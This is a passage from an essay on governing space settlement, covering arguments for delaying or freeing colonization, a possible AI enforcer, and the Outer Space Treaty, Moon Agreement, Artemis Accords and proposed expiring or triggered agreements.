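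The steps could test the nightwatchman as well as the settlers. Habitats around the outer planets could run for decades under trial versions of the AI, perhaps with messages artificially delayed by years, while people on Earth watched for bugs, overreach and ways around the code. But nobody can safely test how it would handle real vacuum decay, and a trial lasting decades would reveal little about how a settlement's values change over 10,000 years.

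Larger units of space could also open in stages. According to *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, the AI Futures Project floats distributing 10% of resources now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. Either approach needs someone to keep the rest of space closed in the meantime. The Earth proposal would give its AI that job, with the power to stop any country from claiming large parts of the universe or sending probes to settle them. The proposal compares such claims to an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England gave up its parts of Canada and received the whole Milky Way outside Earth, though nobody who signed it could have known what they were giving away.

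## The case for holding expansion back

Opening space in stages means keeping most of it closed in the meantime, and some writers would keep nearly all of it closed for centuries. Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, makes the fullest argument for this in *Dark Skies* (2020). He doubts that people can govern a settled solar system safely, so he would put off settling it.

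### Deudney's objection to colonies

Deudney wants a good deal of activity in space, although Milligan (2024) calls the book an example of "space skepticism". In *Brightening the Skies*, the planetary scientist Ian Crawford (2022) explains that Deudney distinguishes three kinds of expansion. Military expansion means weapons and forces in space. Habitat expansion means colonies, mining on moons and asteroids, and very large structures. Planetary security, which Deudney wants much more of, means using space to make Earth safer. It includes satellites that check whether states keep their arms control and environmental agreements, defenses against asteroids, rules on space traffic and debris, and more space science. Deudney also hopes that pictures of the whole Earth will help people think of themselves as one community.

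Deudney bases his objection to colonies on a general claim from geopolitics that new territory or more powerful machines do good only if people also have institutions strong enough to restrain their use. States have not managed this on Earth, where conditions are favorable, so he doesn't expect them to manage it in space. According to *Not so dark skies*, a critical article in The Space Review, he lists six dangers: wars between worlds, deliberate asteroid strikes, the breakdown of treaties that restrain nuclear and other weapons, a totalitarian government on Earth, colonists who evolve into hostile new species, and unforeseeable disasters.

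Totalitarian government is the danger that bears most directly on the singleton. Bostrom argued that independent colonies would end a world government's status as a singleton. Deudney also fears that they could make it repressive. A world government with nobody outside it needs no army against outsiders, but if independent colonies appear, it becomes "one of many world governments", and the need to defend itself may push it toward repression. Deudney does not oppose world government as such. He has argued that nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics almost certainly require some version of it, and the biographical note to his essay *The Dawn of the Age of DART* (2023) lists him as chair of the World Government Research Network's advisory board.

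Deudney therefore wants humanity to "relinquish" habitat expansion, which he defines as forgoing it completely. But he told Crawford that he meant a delay of "at least the next several centuries", since people will eventually have to leave Earth to survive.

### Crawford's federation

Crawford accepts much of this. In a review of *Dark Skies* (2022), he agrees that if nobody governs space, a malicious strike with a large asteroid is almost certainly more likely over the next few centuries than a natural impact that destroys civilization. He disagrees about the remedy, arguing that people must overcome anarchy on Earth anyway. He expects a world government to develop in roughly the same century or so as the first colonies. If it were a federation, it could admit each colony at its founding. The United States grew from 13 states to 50 this way, and every new state joined a structure that guaranteed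 it a republican government. Colonies would run their own local affairs, and Earth would have no outsiders to arm against.

Crawford uses Deudney's own idea of "effective distance", the time a message takes to travel between two places, to answer the worry that the solar system is too big. A message to Pluto takes about five hours, while one from New Hampshire to Georgia in 1787 might have taken weeks. Deudney dismisses a federation of planets as impractical, citing failed attempts to federate the British Empire. Crawford finds that analogy forced. It has some merit, since the failed plans involved distant colonies that already governed themselves, but Crawford would bring colonies into the federation before they reached that point.

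Crawford also mentions the Civil War as the one exception to peace among the American states. The federation survived that war only by defeating the members that tried to leave. An interplanetary federation able to do the same would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense; otherwise it would be an agreement among independent powers. Crawford's reply therefore amounts to control from the start, with a constitution in place of an enforcing AI. It also stops working beyond the solar system, because the effective distance to the nearest star is far greater than it was between Georgia and New Hampshire.

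Other critics say that Deudney never shows that waiting is safer. The Space Review says he doesn't compare a future with settlements to one without them, and Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2023) finds little support for his prediction that his policies would work out better. The Space Review also argues that asteroids, which play an important part in four of the six dangers, make poor weapons. Hitting Earth takes far more precision than making an asteroid miss it, any decent tracking system would notice the change of course, and nuclear warheads are easier to aim and hide. On unforeseeable disasters, The Space Review concedes that more settlements would mean more groups developing dangerous things.

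Its main argument is that settlements could survive a catastrophe on Earth and repopulate the planet. How much this counts against Deudney depends on how long he wants to wait. The usual estimate for an asteroid impact that causes human extinction is about one in 100 million per year, or one in 200,000 over 500 years. Natural disasters are therefore a good reason to leave Earth some day, but only a weak reason to hurry. Nuclear war and engineered diseases are much more pressing, but a colony would have to be fully self-sufficient to help with those, which could take a very long time. Crawford also raises the possibility that, by delaying, humanity may miss a narrow window for getting a foothold in space.

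### Torres and the war of all against all

Deudney is mainly concerned with the solar system. Torres (2018), in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, carries a similar argument to the stars, assuming that no aliens are there already. It has five steps:

1. Settlers diversify. Each planet puts different pressures on its inhabitants, and technology that alters bodies and brains will probably change them even more. Eventually there are many species, with their own languages, religions and governments. Some may doubt that the others are conscious, and so feel no obligation toward them.
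2. Distrust grows. Neighbors who can't read each other's intentions arm themselves just in case, and each mistakes the other's defenses for preparations to attack. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war between parties who all want peace.
3. No common sovereign can keep order. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people escape such fear by accepting a state with a monopoly of force, which he called the Leviathan. But police sent to a planet 20 light-years away would arrive decades too late.
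4. Deterrence fails too. With billions of species about, a victim might not know who had struck it, so nobody need fear retaliation. Defenses have also often lagged behind weapons, and against weapons powerful enough to destroy a civilization, a short period of vulnerability may be fatal.
5. Striking first becomes tempting. A species that bears its neighbor no ill will may still attack, because it fears what the neighbor might do later.

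Torres also made the argument in the journal *Futures*, with a stronger conclusion. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a Philosophical Disquisitions blog post that reconstructs the paper, quotes it as calling every second of delay "immensely desirable". The post points out that, taken strictly, the argument shows only that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. It also suggests that isolation might make war rarer, because Hobbes's trap requires scarce resources and a rival close enough to take them, and settlers 200 light-years apart who rarely communicate may have nothing to fight about.

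### Which steps the reply damages

The astronomer Milan Cirkovic (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, objects to nearly every step, with uneven success.

On distrust, Cirkovic argues that aggression and territoriality are products of natural selection, and that minds which no longer evolve that way would leave them behind. This objection has less force because Torres relies on the security dilemma, which can arise without aggression. It requires only caution and uncertainty, and any mind with something to protect might have both. Cirkovic can fairly reply that Torres hasn't shown that fear alone often causes war.

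Cirkovic's objection about distance is stronger. Torres treats Mars, the nearest stars and other galaxies as one problem, though the delays range from minutes to millions of years. Cirkovic calls delays within the solar system trivial, which seems enough to exclude Mars from the argument. He also compares delays of years or decades to those of ancient empires, especially if people come to live much longer. Kohler's figure of about three months makes that comparison doubtful. Torres's argument that colonies would lack a common sovereign therefore still holds for the stars, at least if a government has to send its officers from home.

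Cirkovic estimates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take as much energy as converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy, and would last at least tens of millions of years. This rules out "galaxy-destroying" weapons in the ordinary sense. The estimate doesn't apply to vacuum decay, which wouldn't need that much energy and which Cirkovic sets aside as pure speculation.

Cirkovic gives two reasons why striking first would be less tempting. Raiding an inhabited system makes no sense while billions of undefended stars are available, and he believes that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage. Only the claim about defenders affects Torres's fifth step, because a pre-emptive attacker wants safety rather than loot. That step holds unless Cirkovic is right about defense.

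Cirkovic's angriest objection is that anyone who thinks diversity leads to war should also want to suppress it on Earth, which he finds repugnant. Technology will make people here more diverse too, and they will live much closer together than settlers around different stars. Torres can answer that the danger is diversity without a common authority, and that a common authority is possible on one planet. The objection still applies to any authority that would keep the peace by keeping people alike, and Cirkovic remarks in a note that all realistic singletons may be repugnant in this way.

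After these exchanges, Torres's remaining worry is about distant settlements with no common ruler and perhaps weak defenses. If someone can build Forethought's nightwatchman, that worry is a reason to wait until it is ready, a much weaker demand than waiting as long as possible.

### A moratorium with an end

Stone's post recommends a ban on interstellar travel until people have worked out how to prevent universe-scale hazards and how to govern a galaxy. Humanity would use that time for a "long reflection", settling moral and political questions before taking irreversible steps. He wants this done early because, while everyone lives around one star, people can still ensure that no future settlement becomes more powerful than the system that governs it. He thinks they would lose this advantage if settlers left soon and drifted away from central control. He isn't persuaded that people must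 leave quickly to be safe, because almost none of the disasters that could strike Earth would leave it less habitable than Mars.

Delay is a loss to anyone who values the lives that settlers might live, and Bostrom has argued that each second of it forgoes an enormous number of them. But his rule, "maxipok", is to maximize the chance that things turn out acceptably, and a temporary ban on expansion that raised that chance would satisfy it. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Torres rejects maxipok in favor of "maximin", which means choosing the option with the best worst case. Someone who follows maximin and thinks interstellar war is the worst case has no obvious point at which to stop waiting.

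Stone's ban might not end either, because nobody can easily tell when a list of universe-scale hazards is complete. Deudney's delay of several centuries, by contrast, could end before the institutions have improved. A workable moratorium would need a condition people could check, such as a proof that an enforcer will keep to its short code.

A ban would also need broad support. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, thinks colonization is more likely to increase total suffering than reduce it, but he doesn't advise people who share this fear to try to stop it. Because so many others care about spreading into space, he would accept colonization in exchange for stronger safeguards. Crawford expects much of the expansion to happen whatever academics say, given the governmental and private interests behind it. Supporters of space settlement might more readily accept a ban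 that ended on a set date, or at least once they had passed a test, than a permanent one.

### Why a central power might forbid colonization anyway

Deudney, Torres and Stone all ask people to hold back for the sake of safety. Robin Hanson thinks a world government might hold expansion back to protect its own control. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, published on Overcoming Bias, he predicts that governance will keep growing in scale, as it has since the time of foraging bands, until a strong world government manages economic competition, population growth and value drift (the gradual change of a society's goals). That government would then notice that independent colonies could undo all of this by letting their populations explode, changing their values and competing with industries at home. Such colonies would also lower the status of whoever ran the central government.

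A singleton's officials could try to control the colonies tightly, but Hanson thinks the distances would make this very hard, and that including colonists in government as equals would slow the government dramatically. One lasting failure, in which some group breaks away and keeps expanding, could undo all the successes. The risk of such a failure grows with the number of colonies and the distance between them, so officials would be strongly tempted to forbid interstellar colonization beyond some manageable limit.

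Such a ban would probably outlast any reason for it, because the officials who could lift it would lose power by doing so. Hanson also argues that a civilization that stays at home would be at a great disadvantage if it ever met an expanding one. He thinks such a meeting might be a billion years away, and that rulers with more immediate concerns might deny the danger.

He also expects rebels to look for a way out. A reader of his essay compares the ban to North Korea's exit controls, which thousands of people a year get past, and wonders what sort of tyranny could cut that number to zero forever. The comparison is a little unfair, because early interstellar launches would be large and much easier to spot than a person crossing a border. But if a one-kilogram probe could start a colony, a small, well-hidden group might be able to launch one.

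### Whether a ban can do without a singleton

Forbidding people to leave is a way of controlling expansion, so advocates of delay need someone to enforce the ban. The obvious alternative to a singleton is a treaty. Each government would police its own launches, and the others would monitor them with the kind of satellites Deudney favors. If a state cheated, nobody could recall its probe, but other states could still punish the cheaters on Earth. The treaty might hold for decades, while only a few governments can build interstellar craft.

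The threat of punishment does little to deter people who leave on the ship or a state too powerful to punish. As launches get cheaper, each government would also have to control every company and sect in its territory. Stone's argument that small risks add up applies to his ban. If the chance of a successful escape is one in 1,000 each year, the chance of at least one escape in 500 years is 39%. At one in 10,000, it is still about 5%.

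The scope of the ban affects how hard it is to police. Stone would forbid only interstellar travel, so people could spend the long reflection building industry on Mars, among the asteroids and around the outer planets. Any of these places might become a launch site. Deudney would forbid those settlements too. His ban would be easier to police, because nearly all heavy industry would stay on Earth, but it would provoke much more opposition.

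An arrangement that could stop even the strongest state from launching, century after century, would come very close to Bostrom's definition of a singleton. It could be a world government, or a group of states that act together so dependably that nobody can defy them. It would still be smaller than Forethought's scheme. It would have one rule to enforce, every place it had to watch would be within a few light-hours, and a government could correct its mistakes. People who dislike a permanent AI guard in every star system therefore have a real reason to prefer a ban, though a ban would still require central power.

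A ban also leaves the nearby stars with no settlers or nightwatchmen, and the first group to evade it would be people willing to defy everyone else. Whoever enforced the ban would need a faster probe ready to go after them, and something trustworthy to put on board.

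## The case for leaving settlers free

If Hanson is right that a world government would forbid distant colonies to protect its control, the ban would also trap everyone who wanted to escape its rule. Advocates of free settlement think the chance to escape is worth some risk. Much of their case comes from Bostrom, even though he believes a singleton could solve problems nobody else can.

### When nobody is left outside

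Any government can go bad, but Bostrom writes that when a singleton does, "a whole civilization goes bad". He lists competition, invasion and emigration as remedies for a bad state, along with two gentler ones. Inventions filter in from other countries, and more successful societies give people a model for reform or revolution. These remedies require other countries, and there are none under a singleton.

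He also thinks that a singleton might last forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop every challenge from within. Its subjects could hardly found a refuge then, because it would control the launch sites, so they would need one founded earlier. Advocates of control say that it must be in place before settlers leave, but the same reasoning implies that settlers must leave before control is complete if there is to be a refuge.

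A colony around another star would restore some of Bostrom's remedies better than others. It could hardly compete with Earth or invade it, and few people could afford to emigrate there. But it could share its inventions and its example by radio. People living under a tyranny could learn from a colony 20 light-years away that others lived better, although the news would be 20 years old and the tyranny might jam the signal.

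Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce the danger by keeping a variety of societies within its borders. That helps while the singleton stays good, but a bad one could abolish the variety at any time.

### Settlements as insurance

Independent settlements might also help humanity survive disasters that have nothing to do with politics, as Cirkovic argues in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that this protection is worth much.

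Thorstad argues against people who think the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall. They need it to fall, because at a constant risk of 20% per century humanity would have only about a 1% chance of lasting 2,000 years. Some of them expect space settlement to lower the risk. Thorstad agrees that it would help against natural disasters, since asteroids are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But he cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts all natural risks over the next century at one in 10,000 and the total risk at one in six. Much of the rest comes from engineered diseases and from AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine either killing everyone on Earth without also reaching a colony on Mars. He allows that people scattered across many light-years might have time to prepare, but he thinks this protection is millennia away.

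Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, accepts that many settlements, perhaps most, would remain vulnerable, but replies that only a minority would have to survive. A hostile AI that spread by radio would need someone to receive it, and some settlers would have left Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons and would want no contact. They might use their own AI to keep messages out, or give up modern technology altogether.

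The arithmetic supports Rendall as long as disasters strike settlements independently. If each of 100 settlements has a 95% chance of perishing, the chance that at least one survives is still above 99%. But if there is also a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that destroys them all, the figure drops to just under 90%, and no number of extra settlements can raise it above 90%.

One reader objected that a hostile AI could send killer probes, which are much easier to send than colonists. Rendall answered that anyone who hunted down hermits would need strange motives, and that defenders who saw the attack coming would probably have the advantage. He made an exception for settlers who had returned to pre-modern life. The exception is a problem for him, because he had suggested giving up technology as one way to stay safe. Thorstad seems right that none of this would lower the risk soon.

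The same colony also can't easily provide both insurance and an example. A settlement that cuts off contact with Earth may be the safest refuge, but reformers on Earth would learn nothing from it. Staying in touch would let it inspire them, but would also expose it to whatever Earth sends.

### What the insurance argument assumes

Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, sets out the argument in four steps:

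1. A catastrophe can end civilization only if it affects every pocket of humanity.
2. If the pockets are "catastrophe independent", so that a disaster in one need not cause a disaster in another, a single catastrophe is much less likely to affect them all.
3. Settling space would make the pockets catastrophe independent.
4. Therefore, settling space would make a catastrophe much less likely to affect them all.

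The third step is true of some catastrophes and false of others. Gottlieb concludes that settlement removes only the part of the risk that settlements don't share. He also points out that settlement may not be the best use of a limited budget for preventing extinction, and that the argument gives no reason to start now, since people could wait until they were wiser or had better technology.

The argument also assumes that the future is worth insuring. Gottlieb borrows a test from Althaus, who asks how many people would have to live in a utopia to make it worth creating a world where 100 others suffer extremely. Someone who gives a very high number and expects settlement to spread suffering should not want the insurance. Gottlieb leans toward settling space, but without much confidence. Rendall concedes that the outcome could be bad overall if most settlements became dystopias, even if some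 turned out splendidly.

None of the four steps mentions self-government. A colony on Mars would survive an asteroid strike on Earth whether or not Earth governed it, so a singleton could build all the settlements and keep ruling them. The insurance argument supports leaving settlers free only as protection against disasters that spread through the government, such as a ruinous policy that every colony must adopt or a flaw in the nightwatchman that guards each of them. A settlement can avoid those disasters only if it can refuse the policy or the nightwatchman.

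### Arguments for self-rule

In *The Transformative Value of Liberating Mars*, Haqq-Misra (2014) argues for a free Mars because of what everyone might learn from it. He thinks people know how to solve problems such as climate change but lack the moral insight to act, and that only experiences that change their values will provide it. A second civilization developing independently on Mars could provide such an experience. He expects this chance to be lost permanently if Earth's nations and companies divide up the planet.

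Haqq-Misra proposes five rules. Settlers give up their citizenship on Earth and become Martians. Nobody on Earth may trade with Mars or interfere in its development. Science may continue if it doesn't disturb that development. Martians alone decide how to use the land, and whatever settlers bring from Earth belongs to Mars permanently. If a SpaceX crew landed first and a Chinese crew later, the two crews would have to settle any dispute over land themselves, and SpaceX would have no say. He wants people to adopt these rules before the first landing, because he thinks Earth's interests will be very hard to remove once they are established.

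The scheme needs an authority on Earth strong enough to stop every government and company from trading with Mars. If that authority were a singleton, it would be enforcing the independence of a planet that could one day threaten it. *A Model for Economic Freedom on Mars* (2024) describes a later version, in which Mars is a sovereign state and the legal equal of Earth, as "admittedly idealistic".

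In *Interstellar Transport* (1968), the physicist Freeman Dyson worked out how hydrogen bombs could propel a ship to the stars. He thought that colonists would gain assurance that humanity would survive any catastrophe in the solar system, and "total independence from any possible interference by the home government". His slower design could carry a town of about 20,000 people for the price of a year's gross national product. No group of dissidents could have raised that much in 1968, so they would have needed funding from the government they wanted to leave. Dyson expected two centuries of economic growth to make such voyages affordable.

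In a 1972 lecture (later posted to an online discussion group by Michael McNeil), Dyson discussed the scientist J. D. Bernal's idea that humanity might split into two species, one remaking itself through technology and the other keeping to older ways. Bernal thought that people would have to scatter through space to avoid intolerable strife as they diverged. Dyson suggested comets as homes and guessed that they might lie only a light-day or so apart, so groups that disagreed might be able to separate without traveling to another star. Torres sees such divergence as the first step toward war, whereas Bernal thought that distance would keep it peaceful. Both may be right at different distances, since settlements a light-day apart would be awkward to govern together but still close enough to fear each other.

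### Freedom from Earth and freedom at home

A settlement free of Earth's government may still have a tyrant of its own. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell argues in *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* (2008) that settlers will depend on one another so heavily that some will gain great control over the rest, and that the usual buffers against tyranny will be weak or missing. Laws to protect freedom may have to be so extensive that they become despotic. In *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny* (2010), he adds that vast distances encourage isolation and self-sufficiency, which help tyrants. Rendall's hermits would seek these same conditions for safety.

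Cockell thinks the survival of liberty on Earth may eventually depend on its spread in space, and he is not arguing for rule from Earth. In a note on his book *Interplanetary Liberty* that Zeringue (2022) published, he recommends assuming that tyranny will emerge and building in checks and balances against it. Gottlieb is less worried, because he thinks many of the freedoms people take for granted depend on conditions on Earth, and he doubts losing some of them would cause suffering on a vast scale. That may be fair for an early outpost that rations its air, but it is less convincing for a mature colony whose rulers still control the air supply.

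Cockell's warning weakens the claim that independence always protects people from bad government. An outside authority that guaranteed each settler's right to leave might do more for settlers' liberty than independence would. But it could also become the bad singleton they had hoped to escape.

### When one settlement's choice falls on everyone

Bostrom's worry about putting all our eggs in one basket assumes that a disaster in one place would leave the others intact. If a settlement could trigger vacuum decay, it would endanger all the others, and each new settlement would add to the danger. The usual defense of liberty, that people may take their own risks, would not apply, because the victims would include people who had never heard of the settlement.

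Advocates of freedom can deny that any settlement could endanger all the others. Rendall argues that isolated worlds could shut out a hostile AI, though he allows that vacuum decay might reach everyone. The advocates would be right if physics ruled out every universe-scale hazard, but nobody yet knows whether it does. Even if it does, their argument doesn't address the children born in a cruel settlement, who never chose to go there.

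Another reply is to accept the danger for the sake of liberty. Dyson came close to this in a 1979 book, which McNeil quotes. He imagined a million species descended from humans spreading through the galaxy. Some would go insane and rule crazy empires, and there would be "conflicts and tragedies", but in the long run the sane would survive better than the insane. This is a reasonable bet if the insane can ruin only their own worlds, but not if one of them can destroy everything, because then nobody would be left to outlast them. Someone could still accept that danger if they thought a permanent tyranny was much more likely, but they would be risking everyone else's lives too.

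The most moderate reply is to accept a very short list of prohibitions and leave everything else to the settlers. Ferguson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars*, propose something similar for several settlements on one planet. A "Survival Layer" of technical standards, for things like radio frequencies and emergency life support connections, would bind every settlement. Settlements could experiment with the economic and political choices in an "Operational Layer", because a settlement with a bad economic system mainly harms itself. No ruler would enforce the standards. If a settlement used the wrong frequencies, its neighbors would cut it off in self-defense, and a settlement with incompatible equipment could not expect rescue.

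Ferguson and Haqq-Misra assume that every settlement stays under the jurisdiction of a state on Earth, so their settlers are not independent. Their penalties also work only on people who need their neighbors, and they admit that cooperation could collapse once settlements become self-sufficient. Losing the right to be rescued would do little to deter a self-sufficient colony willing to risk vacuum decay.

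To enforce even one prohibition against such a colony, an agency would have to be able to defeat it and any other settlement that tried to protect it. An agency that strong would come very close to meeting Bostrom's definition of a singleton, even if it never did anything else. A short list of prohibitions with reliable enforcement is therefore almost the same thing as a minimal singleton. If enforcement is unreliable, settlers remain free and everyone else has to rely on the settlers' good sense.

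Even an enforcer with very limited tools, perhaps only the ability to wreck one kind of machine, would come to need more power to defend itself, because settlers who wanted the machine would try to remove the enforcer.

If an enforcer kept to its list, most of Bostrom's remedies would still work among the settlements. People could leave a bad settlement, copy a good one or compete with both. They would give up only a refuge from the enforcer. People who mainly fear bad governments may find that acceptable, but those who mainly fear the enforcer will have to either deny the danger or accept it.

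## Agreements among powers in place of a single ruler

Since 1967, states have had shared rules for space without a higher authority to enforce them. Some writers would extend this approach to settlement. The powers able to launch would agree in advance on where people may go, what is forbidden and how much each party may take, and each would police its own citizens. No party would need to be strong enough to defeat all the others, which would avoid the risk of one party misusing that strength.

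Bostrom doubts that many independent powers can reliably solve problems such as arms races, and the existing space treaties offer some evidence on whether he is right. Diplomats wrote them with satellites and Moon landings in mind, so we shouldn't expect them to mention self-replicating probes. But if somebody built one, it would matter whether the treaties bind private launches, whether anyone can enforce them, whether a state can leave, and whether they apply outside the solar system.

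### The Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967 and took effect that October. Using United Nations records, the Secure World Foundation (2025) counted 116 parties at the start of 2024, and the 2026 version of the encyclopedia article *Outer Space Treaty* gives 118. No state appears to have withdrawn.

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars "national appropriation" of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. A country that mines an asteroid therefore can't annex it. The article doesn't mention companies or the material they extract, and lawyers have long argued about whether the ban covers either.

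Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state internationally responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorize their activities and provide "continuing supervision". Article VII makes a state liable for damage caused by an object if it launched the object, paid for the launch or provided the launch site. Under Article VIII, the state that registers an object keeps jurisdiction and control over it and its crew, both in space and on another world.

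The Outer Space Treaty sets no limit on how far outer space extends, so on paper Article II's ban on national appropriation covers the Andromeda galaxy as well as the Moon. A company sending a probe to Barnard's star would need some state's permission, and that state would keep legal authority over the probe after it landed, though light delay would leave the state little real control.

Self-replication makes the law harder to apply. Article VIII gives a state jurisdiction over launched objects on its registry and over their personnel. A daughter probe made from the rock of another star system would never have been on Earth, and perhaps no state would have registered it. The settlers' great-grandchildren also hardly seem to be the ship's "personnel". The treaty might therefore apply less clearly to an expanding settlement within a generation, even if everyone tried to obey it.

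Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bars states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around Earth, installing them on celestial bodies or stationing them elsewhere in space. It also bans military bases and weapons tests on celestial bodies. But it allows conventional weapons in orbit, and according to LegaCarta, a database of treaties, states may still carry weapons through space. The Indian defense institute IDSA (2025) also points out this gap for weapons in transit, though it credits the treaty with largely ensuring responsible conduct.

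Space settlement would open another gap in Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty. A one-kilogram probe moving at 99% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. Nothing in Article IV would define such a probe as a weapon before someone aimed it at a target.

The Outer Space Treaty has no court, inspectors or penalties of its own. A state that expects harmful interference from another's project may request consultations. Parties may visit each other's installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies if they give reasonable notice and allow visits in return. This right doesn't cover craft in open space, where engineers would probably assemble a large interstellar probe. Article X only obliges states to consider requests to observe the flight of a space object.

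States have followed the rules better than these weak tools might suggest. No state has claimed territory on the Moon. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over Canada in 1978, Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union paid half. But the United States has accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, and in 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban in Article IV. States have mostly kept the rules where they had little to gain by breaking them, and nobody knows whether they would still do so if they could gain another star system.

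A state that wanted to claim space for itself would not have to break the Outer Space Treaty. Article XVI lets any party withdraw one year after giving written notice, so a government could give notice, prepare its probe during that year and launch on the day its obligations ended. In early 2024, 18 of the 104 members of the UN's space committee had not joined the treaty, including Iran, which launches its own satellites.

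### The Moon Agreement and the Artemis Accords

The Moon Agreement of 1979 was an attempt to settle who owns resources mined in space. It declares the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind" and applies the same rules to every other celestial body in the solar system except Earth. No state, company or person may own the ground or the resources in it. The parties promised to set up an international regime to manage mining when it was about to become feasible, and to share the benefits fairly, with special regard for developing countries.

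Nobody has set up that regime. The United States, Russia and China never joined the Moon Agreement. Some of the strongest American opposition came from the L5 Society, a group of space colony enthusiasts who feared that common ownership would end private settlement. Saudi Arabia signed the Artemis Accords in 2022 and gave notice in January 2023 that it would leave the agreement. Its departure a year later left 17 parties.

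The Artemis Accords, which NASA and the US State Department launched with seven partner countries in 2020, are more permissive about resources. *Oman signed the Artemis Accords* (2026) describes them as principles for civilian activity on the Moon, Mars and other celestial bodies, based on the 1967 treaty. Signatories accept that extracting resources does not in itself amount to national appropriation. They may also announce safety zones around their operations, where others should coordinate with them to avoid harmful interference. The zones are supposed to be temporary, sized to fit the activity and open to free access. Critics worry that a zone around the only ice in a crater would work much like ownership.

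Oman became the 61st country to sign the Artemis Accords in January 2026. In September, Dooren (2026) reported in *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories* that Albania, Croatia, Côte d'Ivoire and San Marino had joined. Shaw (2026) reported in *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* that Uzbekistan became the 77th on 19 October. The number of signatories is a poor guide to how much the Accords would restrain expansion into space, because few of the recent signatories could launch anything, and China and Russia have not signed.

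| | Outer Space Treaty | Moon Agreement | Artemis Accords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 118 | 17 after January 2024 | 77 |
| Legal force | Binding | Binding | Political commitment |
| Private launches | States must authorize and supervise them | States must authorize and supervise them | Covers only those acting on a signatory's behalf |
| Enforcement | Consultations, visits to bases | Consultations, visits to bases | Consultations |
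| Leaving | One year's notice | One year's notice | At any time |
| Beyond the solar system | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |

States have been quicker to join the agreement that requires less of them. The Artemis Accords have more than four times as many members after six years as the Moon Agreement has after 47. This is a bad sign for any treaty that would need to bind every launching state and punish violators.

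### National laws and the talks in Vienna

While the Moon Agreement languished, several countries wrote their own rules. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own, use and sell the space resources they obtain, and it disclaims American sovereignty over the places those resources come from. Luxembourg passed a law on space resources in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021.

These laws partly carry out Article VI by requiring companies to get permission. But each state chooses its own conditions, and a company can look for the most lenient state, as shipowners do when they register ships in Panama or Liberia. A state may also depend on the company it supervises. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) traces SpaceX's dominance to a long American push to deregulate space, and suggests that the company's political power offsets some of the obstacles to its plan to launch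 100,000 satellites.

A working group of the UN space committee's Legal Subcommittee has been discussing space resources since 2021 and is due to finish a set of recommended principles in 2027. The General Assembly might then adopt them in a nonbinding resolution. The committee works by consensus, so any member could block the principles before they reach the Assembly.

The United States has shown little interest in going further. At the UN's April 2026 session, the US delegate called the current legal framework effective and saw no need for "further legally binding agreements", according to the UN transcript *Outer Space*. Another UN transcript shows that a different working group at the session was still preparing a voluntary form for states to report their space activities, which Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty has asked them to do since 1967.

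### Agreements that expire or wait for a trigger

Governments may be slow to negotiate over settling other stars because it seems too remote. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill attributes the lack of serious discussion to this. He thinks the parties regard very rapid expansion within 10 to 30 years as vanishingly unlikely. His proposals try to take advantage of that view, since governments might sign away rights they don't expect to use.

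One proposal is to add a small clause to some future space law or treaty. The clause would either require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system or any claim to resources there, or allow such travel only if others could verify that its purpose was scientific. MacAskill thinks someone could probably get the clause included without much pushback.

Another is an "if... then" agreement, which would lie dormant until some event triggered it. The trigger might be the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly speed up the development of better AI, or the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. The details of the trigger matter. With the 1% threshold, growth in satellite broadband sales could bring the agreement into force long before anyone was ready to launch a probe. Common estimates already put the space economy at around $600 billion, more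 than half of that threshold, but nearly all of it is satellite services and ground equipment.

MacAskill also wants new laws and institutions to expire unless people renew them. He quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that every law naturally expires after 19 years. As an example of temporary terms, he cites Intelsat, the multinational project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders began with interim agreements. They started to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and those took effect four years later. Knowing the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

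The Intelsat method suits some space agreements better than others. If a temporary ban on interstellar launches lapses and nobody has left, the parties can negotiate again from where they started. They can't do that if a temporary agreement allowed launches and probes have already left. A 20-year allocation of star systems would mean very little, because it would expire before most of the probes arrived.

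MacAskill uses the iterated prisoner's dilemma to explain why states might keep such promises. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep their word than if both cheat. If the same two sides meet repeatedly, cheating brings retaliation later, so cooperation can last. He applies this to pledges by the United States and China to limit how many power stations they build each year.

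Cooperation is worth keeping up if *d*, the weight from 0 to 1 that each side gives to the next round compared with the present one, is at least (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*). Here *R* is what each side gets per round when both cooperate, *T* is what a cheat gets in the round when it cheats, and *P* is what both get in each round after trust has collapsed. With payoffs of 5 for cheating, 3 for cooperation and 1 for mutual distrust, *d* needs to be only 0.5.

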